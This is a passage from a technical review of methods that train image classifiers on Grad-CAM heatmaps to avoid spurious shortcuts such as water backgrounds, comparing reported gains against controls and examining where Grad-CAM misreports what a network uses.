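Every measure did far better when training sampled the groups equally. Medina and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary classifier trained with equal sampling and no map penalty. Their ERM baseline uses random sampling, so most of eX2L's 64-point lead over it on Waterbirds could come from the sampling. GroupDRO also samples the groups equally, so it is a fairer comparison, and eX2L's lead over it is 1.5 points.

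Equal sampling can't explain the result on the hard Spawrious test. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. Lynch and colleagues made the same number of images for each of these combinations, so sampling them equally changes nothing, and reweighting can't add missing combinations such as bulldogs in deserts. This test is therefore better evidence for the map penalty than Waterbirds is, despite the large variation between runs.

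Even here, the confounder classifier could rely on the wrong part of the image. Bulldogs never appear with mountains or deserts in the training images, so the dog's breed helps to predict the background. If the confounder classifier uses the dog, its map covers the dog, and the penalty pushes the label classifier away from the region it needs. The backgrounds are probably easy enough to recognise that this rarely happens, but it might contribute to the variation.

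The network's features give more direct evidence that the penalty changes what it learns. Medina and colleagues used MMD to measure the distance between the average features of Waterbirds images with land backgrounds and those with water backgrounds. The distance was 144 for ERM, 128 for GroupDRO and 20 for eX2L. GroupDRO used the same sampling as eX2L, so sampling alone doesn't explain the difference between them. The distance between eX2L's two bird classes was 3,599, so its features hadn't simply shrunk. But the measure compares only averages, so the features could still encode the background in other ways.

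### When the shortcut is on the object

Medina and colleagues reason that a label classifier whose map avoids the confounder's region will have to find features that don't depend on the confounder. This makes sense for a bird in front of water, but in Coloured MNIST every stroke of a red digit is red. The confounder classifier could read the colour from the top of a 3 and the label classifier could read it from the bottom, so both would be using colour even though their maps didn't overlap.

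Accuracy on Coloured MNIST still rose from 25.1% to 67.6%, so much of the gain must come from something other than the stated mechanism, most likely the sampling. With equal groups, half the digits of each class are red and half are green, so colour no longer helps predict the label. In the screening, the MAE penalty gave 5.4% accuracy with random sampling and 66.4% with equal groups.

eX2L also beat GroupDRO here, by 3.8 points. The penalty might help in some way that has nothing to do with location, for example by making it harder to fit the noisy labels. The difference is also small enough to be chance, since GroupDRO's standard deviation was 3.5 points.

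CelebA has a milder version of the same problem. Medina and colleagues point out that hair colour and gender involve some of the same parts of the image, so both maps can legitimately highlight the hair. They think this is why MAE, which penalises agreement in every cell, did worse than cosine similarity on CelebA.

### What each method has to be told

eX2L's main practical limitation is that it requires confounder labels. Medina and colleagues consider this requirement acceptable in areas such as medical imaging, where developers may have to identify confounders anyway. They suggest that a method for discovering confounders automatically could eventually replace the labels.

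Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, replace the labels with an assumption, which is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. They train an ordinary network, which should pick up the shortcut, alongside a second network that tries to avoid its mistakes. Let g_s be the gradient map of the ordinary network and g_t that of the second. After dividing each map by its largest absolute value, they add this loss to the second network's classification loss:

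‖−g_s − g_t‖²

Suppose the ordinary network relies only on water, so its map is (1, 0) for water and bird. If the second network does the same, the loss is 4. If it relies only on the bird, with a map of (0, 1), the loss is 2. Because of the minus sign, the loss reaches 0 only for (−1, 0), where the second network ignores the bird and counts water as evidence against the class. The classification loss has to prevent that outcome, so the balance between the two losses matters.

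Mitchell and colleagues choose that balance using worst-group accuracy on validation images, so they need group labels for those images but not for the training set. In practice, they freeze all but the final linear layer and compare the networks there instead of at the pixels. This could work better than eX2L's maps on Coloured MNIST, because colour and shape may be separate features in the last layer even when they occupy the same pixels. But if the real task is easier to learn than the shortcut, the method would push the second network away from the right features.

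| Method | Extra information about the training images | What it steers the network away from |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | None | Features with the largest gradients |
| DivCAM | None | Brightest cells of its own map |
| *MaskTune* | None | Most important image regions after training |
| Mitchell and colleagues | None, but group labels for validation images | What an ordinary network has learned |
| *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* | Labels for the object and its usual context | The context's map |
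| eX2L | A confounder label for every image | The confounder classifier's map |

Anyone with confounder labels can also use them without maps, as GroupDRO does. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO used the same labels as eX2L and took 14 seconds per epoch, compared with 28 for eX2L.

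## Whether the maps cause the gains in new domains

Methods that train on Grad-CAM maps often change other things, such as how they sample or alter the images, and any of these changes could raise accuracy in a new domain. Even when the gain comes from the explanation loss, the target may not matter, because almost any added penalty makes it harder for a network to fit its training data, which can help when those data are misleading. Researchers have tested for this by replacing the right target with a wrong or random one, and in one well-known case the wrong target worked just as well.

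### The reported gains side by side

The gains below are in percentage points over each paper's own baseline. The baseline is ordinary training, except in the paper by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, where it is a student model trained to match only its teacher's probabilities. A dash means no figure for the spread is available.

| Method | Target for the map | Extra information | Test | Baseline (%) | Gain | Spread over runs |
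|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, Energy loss | Box around the object | Boxes for 1% of images | Harsher Waterbirds, worst group | 39.6 | +16.5 | Up to 7 |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Teacher's map | Teacher guided with boxes | Harsher Waterbirds, absent combinations | 20.5 to 27.5 | +10 to +14 | – |
| Guidance every fifth epoch (2021) | Outline of the object | Human outlines | Six unseen domains | About 50 | About +1.3 | – |
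| ALIGN, from Hong and colleagues | Learned mask | None | VLCS | 64.6 | +1.3 | – |
| ALIGN | Learned mask | None | Terra Incognita | 31.1 | +0.7 | – |
| EGAT | Grey copy of the image | None | VLCS | 61.5 | +4.4 | – |
| TIDE | Masks of object parts | Masks from other models | PACS | 49.4 | +30.7 | – |
| CGC | Own map of an altered copy | None | UnRel | 40.7 | −2.4 | – |
| ACVC | Own map of a corrupted copy | None | Six unseen domains | 52.4 | +7.6 | 0.3 |
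| DivCAM | None (mutes the brightest cells) | None | Terra Incognita | 46.1 | +1.9 | About 2 |
| eX2L, from Medina and colleagues | Away from the confounder's map | Confounder labels | Waterbirds, worst group | 23.7 | +63.8 | 21.1 for the baseline, 0.6 for eX2L |
| eX2L | Away from the confounder's map | Confounder labels | Hard Spawrious, worst group | 54.9 | +11.4 | 8.7 |

The two largest gains, from eX2L on Waterbirds and TIDE on PACS, come from methods that changed much more than the map. A better estimate of the map's effect comes from the closest available comparison without the explanation loss:

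| Method and test | Total gain | Gain over the closest version without the explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| eX2L, Waterbirds | +63.8 | +1.5 |
| TIDE, PACS | +30.7 | +0.2 |
| Rao and colleagues, harsher Waterbirds | +16.5 | +16.5 |
| ACVC, PACS | +14.9 | +1.1 |
| eX2L, hard Spawrious | +11.4 | +11.9 |
| ACVC, six unseen domains | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| ALIGN, VLCS | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | +0.7 | −0.9 |

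Some of these comparisons are imperfect, because GroupDRO stands in for eX2L without maps, based on their shared sampling, and the ALIGN rows rest on the assumption that DRE is ALIGN without its masks. Still, the results show fairly clearly that the explanation loss adds more than two points only where the background is the shortcut and the extra information identifies the object or the background. When the image style changes, the loss adds about one point or less.

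### Why a gain of one or two points means little

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in a testbed called DomainBed, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed as well as the best algorithm. They argue that a method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A researcher can choose them using held-out images from the training domains, by holding out each training domain in turn, or using the test domain itself. Only the last option requires labelled images from the new domain, which a real user wouldn't have.

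Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test domain can make an explanation loss appear to help even when it has no effect. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher tries 20 settings of an ineffective loss and reports the best test score, that score will be about 1.9 points above the true average, while the score of a baseline run only once isn't inflated in this way.

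Small numbers of runs cause a similar problem. With three runs per method and the same standard deviation, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it has to reach about 2.3 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Most of the gains from the explanation loss alone are smaller than that. ACVC's gain of 1.4 points is more credible because its runs varied less.

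Medina and colleagues tuned more carefully than most. They searched 20 random settings, following Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and kept the checkpoint with the best mean of average and worst-group accuracy on validation images. But they also tested five similarity measures in full, which gave eX2L five chances to beat each baseline. On the hard Spawrious test, the five measures averaged 53.8%, about a point below ERM. The best measure's gain may still be real, but someone who picked a measure at random would expect none.

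### Training on the wrong regions

The best-known test of wrong targets comes from visual question answering, where a network chooses an answer to a question about a photograph. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), two methods that train on regions people consider relevant. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. In this study, both methods use gradients for detected objects rather than Grad-CAM maps.

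In the test set, VQA-CPv2, answers occur at different rates than in training. For yes-or-no questions, the more common answer is "no" in training but "yes" in the test. A network that ignores the photograph and gives the most common training answer for each type of question will therefore do badly.

Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with the human regions, then with the importance scores reversed, and then with random scores. They ran each version five times:

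| Target | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people marked as important | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The reverse of those marks | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of target made no significant difference to accuracy. If the researchers had compared training on the human regions only against training without an explanation loss, they would have seen a gain of eight or nine points and could easily have credited it to the human marks.

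Their explanation is that any of these losses makes the network lose what it learned about how common each answer was in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, a dataset where the answers are about equally common in training and testing, the same methods lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

To check this, Shrestha and colleagues designed a loss that uses no regions. It adds a second classification loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. If both losses have equal weight, the score that minimizes their sum for a correct answer drops from 1 to 0.5, so the network can't become very confident. Applying this loss to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy, about the same as HINT or SCR.

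The human regions probably changed what the network learned, though they didn't improve its overall score. With SCR, human regions gave 48.0% accuracy on questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, compared with 45.1% for random regions. Random regions did better on yes-or-no questions, by 74.7% to 70.3%, and the two differences cancelled out. Two SCR networks trained on different random regions were both right or both wrong on 97% of questions, but a network trained on human regions matched them on only 89%.

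The quality of the image data may also have hidden some of the benefit. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the detected objects often lack the information that the human marks are meant to highlight. A mark on a dog can't help much if the detector's features don't represent the dog. They found that these methods can work much better once the evaluation corrects for this.

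The experiment shows why an explanation loss needs a comparison with a wrong target, but its result can't be assumed to hold for image classifiers. In VQA-CPv2 the shortcut is in the question, so a loss that merely disrupts training can weaken it. The shortcut in Waterbirds is in the photograph, and there the content of the target seems to matter, because Petryk and colleagues found that guidance towards the bird and guidance towards the background each helped with its own task.

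### When the right target does matter

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used the same control and got a different result. Their method, also for question answering, adds four losses to the ordinary one. They train the network to:

- answer correctly when it gets only the important regions;
- give every answer about the same probability when it gets only the unimportant regions;
- have small gradients in unimportant regions;
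- have gradients that match the human importance scores.

Only the last two are explanation losses. The other two change the network's input and check its answer, so they require the human marks but not a map.

They tested the method on questions with a different mix of answers from training. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT use ordinary photographs:

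| Training method | CLEVR-XAI (%) | GQA (%) | VQA-HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets when it was given random marks, so its gains depend on the content of the marks. With real marks, it also raised accuracy on questions with the same mix of answers as the training data, which is hard to explain if the losses only made the network forget that data.

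The explanation losses contributed to the accuracy gains. On CLEVR-XAI, matching the gradients to human scores raised accuracy by 4.8 points when used alone, the largest gain of the four losses. Training on the important regions alone raised it by 4.1 points, but hiding random regions raised it by 2.3 points without using any human marks.

The form of the loss also matters. The loss that matched gradients to human scores used cosine similarity. HINT's ranking loss, which has the same aim, scored 38.0% in this experiment and SCR's scored 37.3%, neither of which beat hiding random regions.

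### Arbitrary masks on decoy images

Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar check on image classifiers, including two that train on Grad-CAM maps. They used the decoy digits and clothes, where the shade of a grey square in one corner gives away the class in training. A correct mask marks the square (or the object itself, for HINT). An arbitrary mask marks a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which should be no use to the network. The table gives the change in test accuracy compared with an unguided network, averaged over five runs:

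| Method | What it uses | Digits, correct mask | Digits, arbitrary mask | Clothes, correct mask | Clothes, arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | Input gradients | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Grad-CAM map | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| HINT | Grad-CAM map | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
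| RBR | Influence functions | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |
| Counterexamples | Altered copies of the images | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

CDEP penalises the marked region's estimated contribution to the output, but its gain on digits was almost as large with a useless mask as with a correct one, so the correct mask can't explain most of the gain. RBR, which relies on second-order derivatives, is too sensitive to the mask, and a bad one ruins its performance.

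The Grad-CAM penalty passes the arbitrary-mask test on digits but only partly on clothes, where an arbitrary mask gave more than a third of the gain from a correct one. That gain could be a general effect of adding a penalty, or it could come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, if lowering the map's values at the middle of an image's edge also lowers them in the corners.

Counterexamples are copies of the training images in which random values replace the marked square. Training on them uses the same marks as the Grad-CAM penalty but no explanation loss, and it did better than that penalty on both datasets. However, it needs many more marked images than the penalty on input gradients does, and it gains much less when the mask covers only half of the square.

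Training accuracy is another reason to doubt the Grad-CAM penalty on clothes. A network trained on clothes without squares reached 98.7% accuracy on its training images, but the network with the penalty reached only 90.2%. The penalty therefore seems to have interfered with learning the clothes as well as the squares.

### Better maps without better accuracy

If explanation losses work by making the network rely on the right region, the networks whose maps improve most should also gain the most accuracy. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays and found no such relationship. The explanation losses it tested act on input gradients, so the results don't apply directly to Grad-CAM.

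They created two shifts by controlling which images went into training. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital datasets, while 90% of those in the test set came from the other. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray through the body predicted the disease in training, but the link was reversed in the test.

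They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways, ten times each:

- **Ordinary:** classification loss only.
- **Original penalty:** the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied outside a mask.
- **GradMask:** a penalty outside the mask on the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- **ActDiff:** a loss that makes the network's features for an image match its features for a copy with the background pixels shuffled.
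- **Adversarial:** a second network tries to tell those two sets of features apart, and the classifier learns to prevent it.
- **Shuffled only:** the classifier trains only on the copies with shuffled backgrounds.

The first column for each shift is AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The second is the overlap between the mask and the strongest input gradients, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | Hospital shift, AUROC | Hospital shift, overlap | View shift, AUROC | View shift, overlap |
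|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the view shift, GradMask's maps matched the mask best, but its classifications were no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUROC, although its maps matched the mask slightly less well than the ordinary network's. Viviano and colleagues also measured the overlap by covering parts of the image and recording how much the output changed. With ActDiff, the overlap again fell, from 0.08 to 0.04, so input gradients alone don't explain the mismatch between map quality and AUROC.

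ActDiff, the adversarial method and shuffling use the masks without an explanation loss, and all three beat GradMask on the view shift. The masks therefore contained useful information, but penalising gradients was a poor way to use it.

In a simpler test, accuracy and overlap did rise together. The network had to count crosses in an artificial image, but a marker in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. That marker was outside the mask, whereas the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs inside the mask. A network that relies on the right region can therefore still use the shortcut.

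Another reason, suggested by Viviano and colleagues, is that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern outside it. The classifier trained only on shuffled backgrounds had no normal backgrounds to learn from, yet its maps still highlighted areas outside the mask when it was tested on whole images.

These experiments used only about 5,500 training images for the hospital shift and 2,700 for the view shift. The validation images had the same reversed links as the test images, so the results may overstate how well the methods would work for someone who doesn't know what shift to expect. When there was no shift, GradMask changed AUROC by only 0.01 on either task, but ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task.

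### What a plausible map predicts

Ying and colleagues studied the same question one prediction at a time, using about four million answers from networks trained on CLEVR-XAI. They measured each explanation's plausibility, meaning how well it matched the human marks, and its faithfulness, which they tested by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest and checking the network's confidence.

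When explanations were faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time for the most plausible ones and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. Plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy when explanations were unfaithful. These are correlations, so they don't prove that making a faithful map more plausible will correct an answer.

A network's average plausibility, or how well its explanations matched the human marks, was a poor guide to its accuracy. VisFIS had the highest accuracy of the versions compared, but its explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the human marks, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary network.

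They also tried to predict accuracy on shifted questions without using any shifted questions. A network's accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.86 with its accuracy on shifted ones. Adding measures of whether the network used the right regions lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.85. Such measures can help diagnose a network, but they cannot replace testing it in a new domain.

### Whether the gains survive better pretraining

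Most of the main results for Grad-CAM losses come from ResNets, usually pretrained on ImageNet. Larger pretrained networks might gain less because they already make fewer mistakes. Their pretraining data may also include the supposedly new domain. Images from the web probably include many sketches, so a good score on PACS sketches is weak evidence that a model trained on them can handle an unfamiliar style.

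In the clearest comparison, again from question answering, Ying and colleagues repeated their CLEVR-XAI experiment with LXMERT, a network extensively pretrained on images and text. VisFIS raised LXMERT's accuracy on shifted questions from 73.8% to 74.8%, and the weaker network's from 36.8% to 43.8%. It removed 4% of LXMERT's errors and 11% of the weaker network's, so LXMERT's smaller gain isn't only due to having fewer errors to correct. With random marks, LXMERT's accuracy fell to 71.8%, which suggests that the content of the marks still mattered. Ying and colleagues didn't use LXMERT on the other two datasets because its pretraining had included them.

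eX2L's lead over GroupDRO on the hard Spawrious test was also smaller with ConvNeXt-Base than with the smaller ResNet-50. However, this is only one comparison, the results varied widely between runs, and the two models differ in design as well as size.

CLIP's poor result on Waterbirds shows that pretraining doesn't remove the underlying problem. Chefer and colleagues got gains from pretrained vision transformers, which suggests that training on maps can still help, but they used a different kind of map. It is not known whether a loss on Grad-CAM maps would help a model like CLIP in a new domain.

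### Controls for a convincing test

A study that wants to credit the map for a gain needs several comparisons, all with the same network and pretraining:

- **No explanation loss.** Set λ to 0 and keep everything else, including the sampling, the altered images and any additional losses. For eX2L, this would mean an ordinary classifier trained with equal group sampling.
- **Wrong targets.** Train with random masks, with inverted masks, and with the correct masks shuffled between images. Shuffling keeps the masks' typical size and position, so a correct mask has to beat it by providing information about the particular image.
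- **The same information without a map.** Use the masks to replace the background or to match features, as ActDiff does. With confounder labels, compare against GroupDRO.
- **Equal tuning.** Give every method the same number of trials and choose the settings without using the test domain. If a method comes in five versions, choose between them in the same way.
- **Enough runs.** If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true gain of one point takes about 17 runs per method for an 80% chance of success.
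- **Accuracy on familiar images.** Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well as test accuracy, because a large drop in training accuracy suggests that the loss is just disrupting what the network learned.
- **A direct test of the shortcut.** Change the background while keeping the object, and measure how much the prediction changes. A better Grad-CAM map isn't enough, because the network has been trained to produce one. In the decoy-digit experiment, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced Friedrich and colleagues' measure of heat on the squares from 38.7% to 1.5% in Grad-CAM maps. In maps from LIME, which hides parts of an image to see what changes the output, it fell only from 59.8% to 33.3%.

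## Where Grad-CAM misreports what the network uses

When a heatmap covers the water behind a gull, an explanation loss can correct a real fault only if the network relies on the water. If the map is wrong, the loss penalises the network for something it isn't doing. If the map instead highlights the gull while the network relies on the water, the loss leaves the shortcut in place.

A map is faithful if changing the regions it highlights changes the network's output, and changing the regions it leaves dark doesn't. A map can be faithful even if the network has a bad reason for its answer. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin give the example of a network that identifies boats by the water around them, where a faithful map should highlight the water. They therefore object to judging an explanation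 method by how well its maps match outlines of the object, since a low match may just mean that the network uses the background.

The two problems can be hard to tell apart. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which a marker in one corner served as a shortcut. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner on 100% of test images with the marker, but also on 92% of images without it. The book counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, because the network still depends on that corner internally. That may be right, since a missing marker can also be evidence. But the heatmap alone can't show whether the empty corner affected the output. Testing that would require changing the corner and checking whether the prediction changes.

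### The averaging error

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over all cells, so it can miss large differences in how individual cells affect the class score. For example, a feature map might have two cells, with a value of 3 over the gull and 1 over the water, and feed into a dense layer with a separate weight for each cell. If the gradients are 2 and −2, the gull adds 6 to the class score and the water subtracts 2. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM's map is blank.

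Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j)

The table uses the same two feature values, 3 for the gull and 1 for the water, with three different pairs of gradients. Both maps are shown after the ReLU:

| Gradients | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
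| [2, −2] | [6, −2] | [0, 0] | [6, 0] |
| [−1, 3] | [−3, 3] | [3, 1] | [0, 3] |
| [4, 0] | [12, 0] | [6, 2] | [12, 0] |

The middle row is the most troubling case for training. The gull lowers the class score and the water raises it, yet Grad-CAM's map is brightest on the gull. A loss that rewards a bright map on the gull would already be low, so it would do little to correct the network's reliance on the water.

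Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single dense layer. Before the ReLU, the cells of H add up to the class score minus the bias, as they do for a ResNet, so each cell shows its exact contribution to the score. Their proof does not cover earlier layers or networks that end in several dense layers, such as VGG-16.

They compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 altered so that the maps could differ. Grad-CAM's maps deviated from the true contributions in all 20 classes. But when crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, they more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be the one focused on the object in 18 of the 20 classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines (31.8% compared with 29.1%). A loss that compares a Grad-CAM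 map with an object mask could therefore underestimate how much networks like these use the background.

### Heat on pixels that can't affect the output

In the last row of the table, Grad-CAM gives heat to a cell that has no effect on the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a realistic network in which any heat in the lower part of the map is an error of this kind. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. In the first dense layer, they permanently set the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero.

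Cells in the top five rows still respond to some pixels below those rows, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, can't affect the output. The network reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights zeroed.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone at the bottom. One set joins strips from two ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator asked for one animal stacked on another. They measured heat in the dead zone as follows:

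μ = ‖map values in the dead zone‖₂ / ‖all map values‖₂

A faithful map would score 0. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images, with standard deviations of 0.134 and 0.116. The formula squares the heat values before adding them, so these scores aren't shares of the total heat. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 0.49, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the dead zone than an uninformative map, but still far more than it should. Six other methods that give each feature map a single weight scored between 0.185 and 0.558.

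Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a simple network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer and random weights. They cut off the lower half of its feature maps and prove that, with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value in a cell is still positive wherever the image patch isn't black. This result is weaker evidence than the measurements on the trained network. With random weights, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU removes the negative cases, so the average has to be above zero.

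HiResCAM scored exactly 0 in the dead zone because the gradients there are zero. But it left 61% of the image blank, including a wide band of pixels that can affect the output through the cells above them. Multiplying by the right gradient corrects each cell's contribution but doesn't show which pixels determined the cell's value.

### ResNets avoid the averaging error

Most results from training on Grad-CAM maps come from ResNets, and the averaging error can't occur at a ResNet's last convolutional layer. Global average pooling makes the gradient the same in every cell of a feature map, so there are no gradients of 2 and −2 to cancel when averaged. Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the pooling step to compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM.

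The same argument applies to GoogLeNet and DenseNet. It also holds if several dense layers follow the pooling step, because they receive only each feature map's mean and can't treat its cells differently. The cells may then no longer add up to the score, but the averaging doesn't cause this. The argument fails for VGG-16, for maps taken from earlier layers, and for transformers that predict from a class token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' construction needs a layer with separate weights for each position, so their measurements don't show that Grad-CAM misleads in the same way on an ordinary ResNet, and they leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

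### A cell over the bird can contain the water

Grad-CAM has another source of error, even with a ResNet. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to the size of the image is accurate only if each cell describes the pixels beneath it. Zhou and colleagues assumed this when they introduced class activation maps, and Grad-CAM relies on the same assumption. But a cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can affect its value, grows with every convolutional layer. It can be larger than the whole image, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

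A Grad-CAM map can highlight an object even when most of the score comes from the background, because a cell in the feature map can respond to pixels outside the area it covers. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one over a gull and one over the water nearby. The gull cell has a value of 3, of which 1 comes from the gull and 2 from the water, while the water cell has a value of 0. If the feature map has a weight of 1, the Grad-CAM map is [3, 0]. This correctly shows what each cell adds to the score, but it doesn't show that replacing the water with grass would cut the score from 3 to 1. HiResCAM would give the same map. Comparing the map with an object mask wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all the heat is already inside the mask.

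Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They picked one cell of the last feature maps and changed the image in up to 500 small steps to push that cell's values towards zero. The pixels that changed most are the ones the cell is most sensitive to. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 responded mainly to a local part such as the head or an ear, while others responded to much of the body and the surrounding background. In face-recognition networks, the cells of a shallower network responded to pixels in or near their own areas of the image. In deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face.

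Zhang and Günther conclude that methods based on class activation maps are unreliable. But their evidence is a handful of pictures, and their procedure finds pixels that can change a cell, which may not be the pixels that normally determine it. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) found that features with large receptive fields still carried fairly local information. Replacing small patches of an image with patches that had similar features produced a result that resembled the original. However, the paper used a much older network, and Zhang and Günther found that depth makes a difference.

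So a cell over the bird can carry information about the water, but nobody has measured how much it usually carries in the ResNets that researchers train with explanation losses. Waterbirds would suit this measurement because its birds are cut-outs, so one could paste the same bird onto land and water and record how much the cells over the bird change.

### Randomising the network

A basic requirement for any explanation is that it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, were worried because some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network at all. They proposed two tests:

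- **Random weights:** replace the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output back to the input, and check whether the map changes.
- **Random labels:** shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in an ImageNet network was random. Grad-CAM passed both tests, though less clearly on structural similarity, where its scores were close to those of the failing methods as the weights became random. A smooth, coarse map may score high on that measure whatever it highlights.

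Passing these tests shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the weights and the labels, but not that they highlight the right places. If every Grad-CAM map were turned upside down, the maps would change just as much when the weights changed, so they would also pass, despite pointing to the wrong part of each image. With the masked VGG, a method does pass these tests while highlighting pixels that have no effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to stricter evaluation and didn't intend it as a verdict on existing methods.

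*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) also questions what a failure means. It points out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a trained network and a random one could both highlight the digit for good reason. When Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation's maps for the trained and random networks clearly differed. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due as much to the task as to the method.

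Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using randomisation tests to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network working as before. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

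### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test changes the image instead of the network. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with those the map scores highest, and tracks the network's confidence in the class. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area.

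*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs to compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently. Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 |
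| Insertion, area under the curve (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 |
| Average drop in confidence with only the highlighted region kept (lower is better) | 53.7% | 97.4% |

The sharper maps did worse on every test, apparently because the network used the whole hand. Broad maps have an almost automatic advantage in the last row because they keep more of the picture, but they also did better on deletion and insertion, which depend on the order of the pixels.

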